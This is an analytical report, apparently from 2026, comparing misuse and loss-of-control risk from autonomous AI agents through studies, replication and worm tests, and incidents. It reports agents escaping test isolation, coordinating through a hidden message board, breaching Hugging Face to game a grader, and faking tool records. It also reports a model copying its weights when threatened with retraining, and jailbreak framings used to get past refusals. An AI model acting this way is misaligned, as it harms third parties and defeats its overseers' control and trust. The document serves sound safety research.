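In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) analyse a generic AI company whose agents can edit its code and infrastructure, and potentially the systems that train and evaluate them. They argue that people could lose meaningful control gradually, without any single dramatic failure. They define loss of control as the point at which people cannot reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the agents' changes in time to prevent serious harm. By this definition, speed matters as much as skill. They ask, for example, whether a 30-minute monitoring delay is adequate given how fast agents act. An agent that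 could not run a small business for a week might still be able to make a monitoring script skip one folder in a few seconds.

Experiments in *The Missing Boundary* (2026) also suggest that access matters. The researchers varied three conditions: pressure to reach a goal, weakened constraints on the agent, and an opportunity to take an unsafe action. They ran five models through every combination of these conditions in six domains, for 1,200 runs in total. In the cloud recovery domain, for example, the unsafe action was to activate a shared emergency access route. No run without an unsafe opportunity ended in loss of control, as expected, since the agent had no unsafe action available. Loss of control occurred mainly when an opportunity coincided with weakened constraints, and pressure made only a modest difference.

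People can create both those conditions without changing the model. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) similarly argues that people become less able to monitor and correct agents as they give them more autonomy and broader access to tools. Anthropic's threshold for high-stakes settings reflects the same concern, since it requires only moderate autonomy.

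A defender of the premise can reply that tampering with a script leads to severe harm only if something exploits the hidden change, perhaps over months of code reviews, software updates and retraining. This is the gap METR found in early 2026 between starting a rogue deployment and sustaining one. On this view, severe harm still requires a great deal of autonomy at some point.

However, the model that starts the process need not have that autonomy itself. A moderately capable model could weaken the safety training of its successor, and the successor could then carry out the steps that require autonomy. A company that relied on the first model's autonomy score would see no cause for alarm when intervention was easiest. The premise is more plausible for the whole chain of events than for each model in it.

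### Concealment and obedience

Even if misuse and loss of control required the same planning and technical skill, a misaligned model would also need a tendency to act on its harmful goal and the ability to hide that tendency from its developer. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) concedes that capability tests alone may offer limited insight into models that deceive or scheme.

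An attacker's agent also has to hide, but from victims, hosting companies and the developer's abuse team. The attacker can do some of the hiding, for instance by spreading a job across many accounts so that each request looks harmless. A misaligned model has to fool a company that can read its logs, retrain it and put it through the same situation many times, so success at one kind of concealment is weak evidence of success at the other.

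The attacker also needs a model that complies. *Misalignment or misuse?* argues that people could not carry out a catastrophic plan with a highly advanced AI system unless its goals matched theirs closely enough for it to follow the plan reliably. Making a model more obedient to its users could raise the risk of misuse and lower the risk from misalignment without changing its autonomy score. The paper presents this as a tradeoff that depends on circumstances. A single model can still have both faults, helping a criminal with one task and misleading its developer about another.

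The reply to this objection is that a company has reason to prepare for both criminal misuse and hidden goals as soon as a model has the relevant ability, because it knows criminals exist and cannot rule out hidden goals. Koessler and colleagues point out that a model's capabilities are easier to evaluate than its risk, and Carlucci and colleagues consider tests of propensity too immature to supply reliable estimates.

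That is a sensible policy, and it supports using one threshold as an early warning for both dangers. This is a weaker conclusion than that one score measures both. The policy works just as well if the two danger levels are far apart, provided the company sets its threshold at the lower one and accepts that some safeguards will arrive before they are needed, so it does not show that the levels are close together.

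### Separating the actor from the ability

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, developed a scheme that avoids the third premise altogether. They describe each risk using three variables:

- the deployment environment, meaning the setting in which the model runs and the resources and restrictions it finds there
- the threat source, meaning whoever or whatever drives events towards harm
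- the enabling capability, meaning what the model must be able to do for the harm to happen

The laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applies the scheme to seven areas of risk, including cyberattacks and self-replication. For cyberattacks, the threat source is malicious people, from criminals who want to automate their attacks to state-backed organisations. Possible environments include anonymous criminal servers, a network of more than 50 hijacked computers, and isolated machines in a government safe house. The enabling capability combines computer security knowledge with general abilities such as coding, reasoning, following instructions and using tools.

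In the self-replication case, the threat source is a mismatch between the system's intended objectives and its behaviour. The environment is a computer cluster with its own quotas and access controls. The enabling capability is the same set of general abilities, without the specialised security knowledge.

The same abilities therefore appear in both analyses, but the actor and setting differ. An evaluator can use the results of a coding test for both risks without assuming that the risks are equally large. The scheme's overview page, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, lists external malicious actors as the threat source for misuse, and the model's propensity to undermine control as the threat source for loss of control. Its other two categories are accidents, which come from human error or the model's misjudgement, and systemic risks, which come from a poor fit between AI and existing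 institutions.

One result from the laboratory's 2025 tests suggests why propensity should be a separate variable. When a service became overloaded, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen-2.5-72B both launched copies of themselves in all ten trials. This was a reasonable way to do the job, but Qwen made more copies than necessary every time and Claude never did, so the models differed in restraint.

The scheme is harder to apply when a person and a model both contribute, as with the card thief whose agent carried on after the order to stop. In *The Conscience Fallacy*, Singhal (2026) objects to definitions that leave out the people in such cases. Singhal argues that OpenAI's definition omits the person who gave the order because it treats replication on instruction and replication on the model's own initiative as one capability of concern. The Shanghai scheme includes that person under misuse, but under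 loss of control it too treats the model as the source. An evaluator could answer part of this objection by listing more than one threat source for a case.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Separating the actor from the ability also lets us write the two risks as calculations. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) breaks misuse down into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage when it does. The example here follows that pattern but counts severe incidents and leaves out the damage from each. All the numbers are invented.

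Suppose that 50 attackers each make 20 attempts a year to use an agent for a severe attack, for a total of 1,000 attempts. One percent get past the safeguards, and 2% of those succeed:

1,000 × 1% × 2% = 0.2 expected incidents a year

That is one incident every five years on average. The same model also carries out 10 million ordinary runs a year. One in a million turns harmful without anyone asking, which makes ten harmful runs. Oversight misses 10% of them, and 2% of those it misses succeed:

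10,000,000 × 0.000001 × 10% × 2% = 0.02 expected incidents a year

This comes to one incident every fifty years. The table shows what happens when the model becomes more capable and the company then improves its safeguards, with each row building on the one above.

| Change | Misuse, incidents a year | Misaligned action, incidents a year |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| The success rate doubles from 2% to 4% | 0.4 | 0.04 |
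| The share of attempts that get past safeguards falls from 1% to 0.1% | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| The share of harmful runs that oversight misses falls from 10% to 5% | 0.04 | 0.02 |

Doubling the success rate doubles both risks, and this part of the argument for a shared threshold is sound. Better misuse safeguards then reduce misuse by nine-tenths but leave the risk of misaligned action unchanged. The combined risk falls from 0.44 to 0.08 incidents a year, while misaligned action's share of it rises from one-eleventh to half. A company that looked only at the total could miss that change.

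The two success rates are equal here only for simplicity. An attacker can help the agent with the steps it finds hardest. Suppose an operation has five steps and the agent has a 46% chance of completing each. Alone, it finishes with probability 0.46^5, or about 2%. If a person reliably handles two of the steps, such as passing an identity check and laundering the money, the probability rises to 0.46^3, or about 10%. A misaligned model has no such help, but it may have better access. An agent that already has permission to edit the company's code can skip the break-in an outside attacker would need. Which success rate is higher therefore depends on the task and the setting.

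The other factors may not stay fixed either. Criminals will probably make more attempts once they hear that an agent works, and a company will probably give a better agent more jobs. Huang and colleagues found that versions of Alibaba's Qwen models with extended reasoning were more capable and showed stronger misaligned motives. If a more capable model's success rate doubled and oversight missed 20% of its harmful runs instead of 10%, because it was also better at hiding them, misaligned incidents would quadruple to 0.08 a year.

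The misuse estimate also has better evidence behind it, because researchers can draw on records of past cyberattacks and on experts who know how criminals work. For loss of control, as Carlucci and colleagues point out, there is no established way to break the path to harm into measurable steps, and no catastrophic case from which to estimate a rate. The one-in-a-million figure would be especially hard to check. A company would need about 3 million test runs without a harmful one to be 95% confident that the true rate was below one in a million. Even then, the result would mean little if the tests differed from real work or the model behaved better because it recognised that it was being tested.

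### Which parts of autonomy both actors need

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates autonomy from capability, external access, persistence and strategic competence, and notes that different routes to harm may involve different combinations of these factors. A similar division helps sort the parts of autonomy this report has described.

The capabilities that serve both an attacker and a misaligned model are long-horizon planning, tool use and recovery from errors. An agent needs them for any long task, whether a criminal chose its goal or it acquired the goal in training. People can do some of this work for the agent, but each step takes them time, so improving these capabilities makes an attacker more productive. It also makes a misaligned model more dangerous.

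Resource acquisition and replication matter more to a model acting alone outside the company than to a criminal. A criminal can open accounts, pay for servers and, with stolen weights, start copies by hand. An agent that does this unaided helps the criminal expand, but a model acting alone cannot continue without these abilities. A misaligned model inside the company may need neither while the company provides its computing power.

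The persistence skills useful to an attacker's agent only partly overlap with those useful to a misaligned one. Both agents benefit from surviving attempts by hosting companies and the police to shut them down, but only the misaligned one has to resist its own principal. An extortionist would usually prefer an agent that stops when told to, if only to avoid attracting attention after the ransom is paid.

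The ability to deceive the developer, including during safety tests, is useful mainly to a misaligned model. Willingness to follow harmful orders matters only to an attacker, and it is a propensity rather than part of autonomy. A highly autonomous agent might refuse all the criminal requests that a much weaker one would accept.

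## What tests of autonomous ability show about each danger

Most tests of autonomy measure only what a model can do. Testers choose a task that a criminal's agent or a runaway agent would need to do, such as renting a server or installing a model on another machine. They tell the agent to do it and record how far it gets. As in misuse, the agent is working for people who want the result. Success is evidence that the agent can do the task on request, but not direct evidence that it would do it unasked.

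The result still matters for loss of control, because a model that can rent a server for a tester can also rent one for its own purposes. But the test resembles that danger less closely, because a misaligned model would also have to hide the attempt from its developer, and testers seldom require that.

### The first replication tests

METR's 2023 pilot study of autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) became a model for later tests. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) built four agents from GPT-4 and Claude models and gave them 12 tasks. The easiest was to find a password in a filesystem. One of the hardest was to obtain a student's university login with a deceptive email, which the student had agreed to as part of the study. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. In the email task, one agent researched a different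 person with the same name.

Kinniment and colleagues wanted to measure the agents' ability rather than their inclination, so they overrode refusals. When an agent wrote that it could not complete a task, a human overseer replaced the sentence with a promise to make a plan, and the agent usually carried on. The overseer did this ten times in the email task, for about 6% of the agent's actions. Overriding refusals makes sense in a test for misuse, because someone who stole the model's weights could train the refusals away, but it also discards the little evidence the test produced about willingness.

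The pilot's definition of ARA did not require an agent to steal its own weights, because Kinniment and colleagues wanted the threshold to hold even if someone had already leaked or stolen them. The tasks therefore matched the situation of an agent run by a thief quite well, but they did not test whether a misaligned model inside a company could steal its own weights, which it would have to do first.

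RepliBench, a set of tests from 2025, included that step. Black, Stickland and colleagues built it at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation. Its 86 tasks, in 20 families, cover obtaining resources, getting model weights out of a company, setting up copies on new machines, and keeping them running for long periods. None of the five models tested posed a credible threat of self-replication at the time, though they succeeded on many components. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families.

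Those scores used a measure called pass@10, which counts a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds. An agent that succeeds in only 7% of its attempts would still have a slightly better than even chance of solving the task:

1 − 0.93^10 ≈ 52%

Success in at least one of ten attempts is a reasonable measure of misuse risk, because an attacker can usually retry and keep the attempt that works. A misaligned model may not get a second try if its developer notices the first, so its success rate on a single attempt is more informative.

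Scores on autonomy tests rose quickly in these years. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that GPT-4o completed none of the autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) tasks in 100 trials, although it managed steps such as logging into a remote machine. The automatic grader wrongly passed a few runs, including one in which the agent started the right kind of web server but did not connect it to the language model it was supposed to run. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found that success rates on the institute's own self-replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

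### Replication from start to finish

RepliBench tested the parts of replication separately. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research group Palisade, combined them in one task. Palisade started an agent on one server and told it to break into a second, which ran a deliberately vulnerable web application. The agent then had to copy a model and the software that turns it into an agent to the second server, and start the copy. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests.

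| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate without refusals | Success rate over all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |

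The Claude and GPT agents had no access to their own weights, so they installed a copy of Qwen3.5 instead. Their scores measure skill at breaking in and setting up a model, which is most of replication but leaves out stealing the model's own weights. The Qwen models, whose weights anyone can download, did copy themselves. In a separate trial, Air and colleagues gave a single instruction to Qwen3.6-27B running on a machine in Canada. It copied itself to a machine in the United States, which led to a further copy in Finland and then one in India, each made by the copy before it. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened until the researchers ended the trial.

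The two success rates in the table apply to different attackers. Someone who rents access to GPT-5.4 and asks once would get a working copy about 15% of the time. Someone who finds a wording that the model accepts would succeed closer to 33% of the time. The rate without refusals is the more relevant one for the Qwen models, since their users can retrain them not to refuse. Air and colleagues found that the refusals were inconsistent, and that describing the task as a competition or a safety test could get around them.

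Neither rate estimates how often a model would replicate without being asked. The refusals are at best weak evidence about this, because a model might refuse a stranger's request to hack a server but still copy itself when threatened with replacement.

The targets were easy to attack. Each had a single flaw and no defensive layers, and the agent knew its address. Each also needed expensive graphics processors and enough room for the model, about 119 gigabytes for Qwen3.5. Air and colleagues suspect that the main obstacle outside the laboratory would be finding reachable, vulnerable machines with this hardware. A security expert cited in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* thought that attackers using these abilities were a more immediate worry than rogue systems roaming the internet.

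Air and colleagues also see extra barriers for a rogue system. A leading company's model would have to get its own weights out of the company, or recreate them, and then find much more hardware than a small Qwen model needs. An 81% success rate at installing someone else's model is therefore better evidence about misuse than about loss of control.

### Worms that carry their own model

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to the next. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues built one for *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026). It works out a new plan of attack for each machine it targets and runs its language model on the machines it has captured, so the attacker pays nothing for each further infection and no AI company can end the campaign by closing an account.

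*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that, in 15 experiments, each lasting a week, the worm copied itself to an average of 20.4 of the 33 machines on an isolated network and reached as many as seven generations. The researchers deliberately made the network vulnerable and did not try to make the worm stealthy. The experiments are therefore good evidence of adaptation, but they provide little evidence that such a worm could stay hidden.

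Anthropic tested whether AI models could replicate themselves on much cheaper machines. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) used small models with public weights and devices such as smart ovens and television boxes. A model with 9 billion parameters got a language model running on 8 of the 9 types of hardware tried. The paper reports that models of up to 30 billion parameters could already do many of the individual steps of replication but made mistakes when combining them.

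In another experiment, the researchers split a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 television boxes that cost about $55 each, because no single box had enough memory for it. The model ran, but *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) reports a speed of 0.39 tokens a second. At that speed, it would need about seven hours to write 10,000 tokens, which are words or parts of words. An agent this slow could still spread, but it would take a long time to do anything that required much reasoning.

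The test of full replication used eight cloud computers set up to behave like Android devices. Researchers planted a worm on one of them and told it to find the others, copy itself to each and start a working model there. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2, a larger public model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials. No smaller model completed the whole task. Notes left for later copies raised the small models' success at the setup step from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones.

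Zhou and Freeman forecast that small models would match GLM-5.2 on these tests by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their historical rate. They expected a real replicator to spread slowly, with the number of copies doubling over days. If the number doubled every three days, one infected device would still become about a thousand in a month.

The tests were simpler than the real world in several respects. Saxton notes that Zhou and Freeman treated the results as an upper bound because the target devices required no login, and that they wrote, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) adds that the researchers had removed some security steps. Gregory Kurtzer, who runs the software company CIQ, objected in Nolan's article that Anthropic's own testing software had launched the agents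 and that the researchers had explicitly told them to spread. According to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026), other critics pointed out that the model controlling the worm ran elsewhere.

Some of these objections are more serious than others. Ordering the models to spread is normal in a test of ability, but it means the test can't show what they would do without being told. The missing login is a bigger problem because many real devices require one, though some are badly secured. The location of the controlling model probably matters most. If the worm depends on a model running somewhere else, defenders can stop it by cutting that connection, and the test has not shown that a copy could keep running on the hardware it captured.

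People supplied the goal in both worm studies, so both test misuse. They are also relevant to loss of control, because a worm that runs on captured machines can't be shut down from one place, and even the person who released it may be unable to stop it.

### An attack on a hardened network

The most demanding recent test of autonomy is officially a hacking test. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the institute's hardest cyber range, a simulated company network that testers let a model attack. Earlier ranges had a weak route built in for models to find. AISI gave Zero Energy stronger security controls and planted no route, so a model had to find one the designers had missed.

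In April 2026 AISI was still using a much easier range, a small and weakly defended network. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Zero Energy then took five months to build. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

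The two models had no human help during the runs. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. They planned over long horizons and recovered from errors far better than the 2023 agents did, and both an attacker and a misaligned model could use these abilities. AISI judged that the results supported OpenAI's view that the models meet its Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

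The test conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what a member of the public could get from them. Nobody was defending the network during the attack, and a setup mistake gave the models more initial access than the designers intended.

The accidental extra access weakens the result more as evidence about misuse than about loss of control, because a criminal usually starts outside the network and would have to gain that access first. A misaligned model inside an AI company may already have such access, so this part of the test could be fairly realistic for loss of control. The lack of defenders seriously limits what the result shows about either danger.

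Zero Energy also tests only some parts of autonomy. The models did not have to earn money, pass an identity check, copy their weights or keep running while someone tried to shut them down. A model could solve the range every time and still be unable to sustain itself for a month.

### Testing for an attacker and testing for a hidden goal

Elicitation is the work testers do to bring out a model's full abilities. If they do too little of it, a dangerous model can get a low score. The right kind of elicitation depends on which danger they are testing for.

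To assess misuse risk, testers have to get at least as much out of a model as a determined attacker could. An attacker can reword a request that the model has refused, try hundreds of times, write better software around the model and, with access to the weights, retrain it. Kinniment and colleagues expected retraining to make their agents substantially more competent, even if the training had some other purpose. They warned that their results covered only what four particular agents had done with a model and did not put an upper limit on the risk from it.

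Scaffolding, the software surrounding a model, can also make a large difference. AISI found that the best scaffolding in late 2024 raised average success on a set of software engineering tasks by almost 40% compared with a minimal version. Air and colleagues did not optimise their scaffolding for any of the public models or retrain any of them. Qwen3.5's failures after it had broken in and begun to copy itself typically came from running out of space for its working text or from file transfers timing out. An attacker could probably fix some of these problems, and so would likely succeed on that target more often than the 19% measured.

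In such a test, the testers assume that the model is doing its best unless it openly refuses. They cannot assume this about a misaligned model, which might sandbag (fail on purpose) to avoid stronger safeguards. AISI found that models could sometimes sandbag when prompted to, but by late 2025 it had no evidence of any model doing so spontaneously. That is only mildly reassuring, because skilful sandbagging would look like a lack of ability.

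If a model isn't trying, giving it more attempts and better tools will not help much. Retraining might help, since rewarding each success gives the model a reason to use its ability. But the model could hold back during retraining too if it recognised the training as a test. Testers can also look for odd patterns, such as failing simple versions of a task but passing harder ones, or scoring lower when the instructions mention safety.

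Tests can mismeasure a model's behaviour as well as its ability if the model recognises that it is being tested. It may behave well because it expects someone to be watching, or badly because it treats the situation as unreal. Anthropic found four incidents in which Claude reached real systems during hacking tests after being told it was in a simulation without internet access.

To learn about propensity, testers have to give the model an ordinary task and an opportunity to do something harmful, then see whether it takes the opportunity without being told to. Air and colleagues recount an experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) on Claude 3 Opus. After training on documents which indicated that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests, the model copied its weights out in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the control condition. The skills needed were presumably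 the same in both conditions, so a test of ability could not have detected the difference.

Models have usually tried to replicate only in response to a particular trigger. Air and colleagues mention another study in which more than half of the models tried to replicate under operational pressure, whereas AISI saw no spontaneous attempts in its tests up to 2025. These findings are compatible, because the models under pressure had a practical reason to copy themselves and the access to do it.

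Newer models may take unsanctioned actions with less provocation. In September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software or services they depend on. The same model later solved Zero Energy when instructed to. Together, these results indicate that OpenAI's models were improving at hacking while also becoming more inclined to do it without permission. However, the model may have detected that it was in a simulation, so it is uncertain how far the finding about unsanctioned attacks applies to real work.

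### What a pass or a fail proves

Passing a test here means completing the dangerous task, and how much that proves depends on how hard the task was. Kinniment and colleagues chose tasks that were easier than replicating in the real world, so an agent capable of ARA should have managed most or all of them. Failing was therefore good evidence that an agent was far from ARA, but passing would have proved little. Solving Zero Energy, by contrast, is strong evidence of a dangerous ability, but GPT-5.6 Sol's failure leaves open whether the model could break into the many companies with weaker security.

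For misuse, a pass is fairly direct evidence that somebody with the same access to the model could use it to do the same task, at least against targets no better defended than the one in the test. The developer then has to find out how many people would try and whether its safeguards would stop them.

A failed test supports the opposite conclusion only if the testers tried as hard as real attackers would. Even then, attackers can do the most difficult steps themselves and make many more attempts than a testing team. GPT-4o had no successes in 100 trials, but its true success rate could plausibly be as high as about 3%, because an agent with that rate would fail all 100 trials about 5% of the time (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05). At 3%, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts could expect 30 successes.

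A failing result can also go out of date within months. GPT-5 never completed the replication test that Air and colleagues set, but GPT-5.4, released seven months later, completed it in a third of the runs in which it did not refuse. A model that fails one hard test may also pass another. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which covers attacks on real software and hardware, the model solved none of the challenges in the "Elite" category but then solved Zero Energy in every run that finished.

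Passing a test of autonomous ability shows that a model could cause loss-of-control harm if it had the goal and the opportunity. This is not evidence that the model has the goal, but the developer can no longer claim that a misaligned version would be too incompetent to be dangerous.

A model's failure on one of these tests is reassuring about loss of control only if the model had at least as much access as it has in its daily work and the testers have some reason to believe it was trying. If it failed on purpose, the developer would wrongly conclude that it lacks the ability, when it has the ability and is willing to deceive its testers.

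## Incidents in which attackers and models used the same abilities

In September 2025, Anthropic discovered that a group of spies was using its model Claude to break into companies and government agencies. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, though nobody had asked them to. In both cases, the AI agents found flaws in other people's systems, collected passwords and access keys, and moved from one machine to the next.

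### An espionage campaign run through a coding agent

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and connected it to mostly standard open-source security tools.

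People chose the targets. Claude then mapped each target's network, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tested stolen credentials and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. It needed a person's approval to move from searching to attacking, to use stolen credentials and to take the final selection of data. In one sequence, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

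Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, based on the volume and pace of requests, which peaked at several operations per second. The estimate doesn't mean that Claude could have run most of the campaign alone, because "tactical" work excludes choosing the victims, and an operator could have prevented hours of Claude's work from having any effect by withholding approval for two minutes. Anthropic could also see only what happened inside its own product, so it may have missed some of the human effort.

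Claude overstated its findings and occasionally made them up, reporting credentials that didn't work or presenting public information as a discovery. The spies had to check its results, which slowed them down and meant that people did part of the error recovery. Anthropic considers this unreliability an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Claude's training to refuse harmful requests failed first. The operators said they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were testing defences, and they split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. Anthropic's monitoring eventually caught them because the activity went on for so long. Over the next ten days, the company banned accounts as it identified them, warned affected organisations and contacted the authorities. The bans could not undo the intrusions, and Anthropic found signs that the group had already passed its access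 to some networks on to other teams.

### The breach of Hugging Face

Starting on 7 July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to turn a known software flaw into a working attack and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The agents ran on virtual computers that were supposed to be cut off from the internet, and OpenAI intended each agent to work alone.

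OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) both describe what happened next. For METR's investigation, two of its employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI.

The agents could install software through a shared service. One agent, stuck on its task, discovered that it could leave messages for others there by creating folders with the messages as folder names. About 1,200 agents found this message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. On 10 July, one of them found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. The next day, agents used previously unknown flaws to run commands on Hugging Face's servers, then spread through its infrastructure. About 700 agents took part in the attack,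 roughly 95% of them running on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody at OpenAI chose the victim or approved any step.

The known harm was modest compared with the access the agents had gained. They ran commands on dozens of servers and obtained some private data. GPT-5.6 Sol agents also copied private evaluation data into a public dataset. Paubox reports that Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that the agents had permission to make changes, but Hugging Face says that no unauthorised software change shipped. Other victims included a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company. After Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July, agents continued to attack OpenAI's research network, and by 19 July they had administrator access to one of its clusters.

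The agents got past OpenAI's isolation by finding previously unknown flaws in the shared service. Other safeguards were not running. OpenAI had switched off the filters that its public products use to block hacking, because it wanted to measure hacking ability. It monitored models' written reasoning in many training runs and in most internal coding work, but not in these evaluations. OpenAI says the monitoring system it had in August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI had already studied the incident when it tested the system on it, so it knew what to look for.

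OpenAI's staff also had several earlier warnings. In late May, an internal team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool raised an alert on 27 June, which responders traced to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. The staff on call decided the evaluation did not need to stop. In early July, the agents' traffic crashed the shared service. OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to erase the message board, and restarted its evaluations. Agents had set up a new board by 8 July.

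### Whether the agents had a goal of their own

The agents were mainly trying to get passing scores on their assigned tasks by means the instructions prohibited. Many of those tasks were impossible. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited through the specified flaw. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198.

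Within hours, the agents had worked out how to compute the flags without attacking the target programs. But they had read the paper on ExploitGym and concluded that an automated grader would inspect their records and reject a flag obtained this way. METR found that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked, while OpenAI puts more weight on a search for solutions to the tasks. Neither says the agents attacked in order to survive or escape from OpenAI. OpenAI's version of the grader did not inspect the records, so the agents could have passed without the attack by submitting the flags they already had.

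A model can be misaligned in the sense used here without having any long-term plan of its own. Some commentators conclude that nothing went "rogue" in the breach. Loughborough University's *AI models ‘escaping’ test lab isn’t evidence of rogue AI*, based on an interview with the cybersecurity professor Oli Buckley, explains it as a search for information that would help complete the test. That describes the motive fairly, but it doesn't make the models aligned. OpenAI wanted to find out whether an agent could exploit a particular flaw, and an agent that fakes success defeats that purpose. Some agents also wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside the task's scope or unauthorised, then did it anyway.

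The agents also adopted one another's goals, which is harder to explain as pursuing an assigned task. One agent wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, but went ahead after another agent posted "GO" and a six-minute deadline. Others gave up their own chance of passing to run risky experiments for the group. OpenAI believes that the agents first communicated without authorisation because they generalised from training in which agents were supposed to work together. Some agents refused to join, and one called the attack "clearly unethical". But of the 533 agents that METR counted as established on the board when the attack began, more than 90% took part.

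METR also found that agents had faked tool records in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. All the faking it found was small in scale, and agents that explained their interest in altering transcripts said they wanted to fool the automated grader rather than people. The same technique could still mislead a human investigator.

METR's evidence about motive is unusually direct, because the investigators had the agents' messages and written reasoning. The details are less certain, because the three investigators had far too much material to read themselves and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to analyse it. They could not rule out that its analysis was deliberately misleading. They also did not examine how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

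### Other incidents in 2026

In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute disclosed that two companies' models had behaved harmfully during its hacking tests. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol acted against real people and organisations, including by trying to trick people into adding malicious code to an open-source project. According to Fortune (2026), the agents running on Mythos created fake profiles, attacked service providers and then erased the evidence. *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed two more test escapes the same day.

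The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) rates three of the summer's incidents at Level 2 on its loss-of-control scale and raises the question of whether the leading companies have crossed a shared capability threshold. Similar behaviour appeared in models from two companies, which makes it less likely that the cause was a peculiarity of OpenAI's training. But the Hugging Face and AI Security Institute cases both began with instructions to hack something, so they are weak evidence of how often the same models would break into systems during ordinary office work.

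Some incidents that people call rogue are closer to human error. For example, Anthropic's agents reached real systems after testers told them they were in a simulation. A speaker quoted by Fortune objected that those agents "were just doing exactly what human beings told them to do". Higgins (2026) makes a similar objection in *There are no “rogue” AI agents* about agents that OpenAI says accessed Australian and US government databases, arguing that nobody appeared to have restricted them from doing so. The objection is much weaker for the Hugging Face incident, because OpenAI had tried to block internet access and the agents got around the block only by exploiting software flaws.

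### How far the abilities matched

The table compares the espionage campaign with the Hugging Face breach on the parts of autonomy, plus concealment.

| Ability | Espionage campaign, 2025 | Hugging Face breach, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Long-horizon planning | Claude kept track of operations over several days, and people approved each escalation | Agents planned over several days and gave one another assignments |
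| Tool use | Claude used mostly standard tools, in a framework the attackers had built | Agents built and shared many of their own tools |
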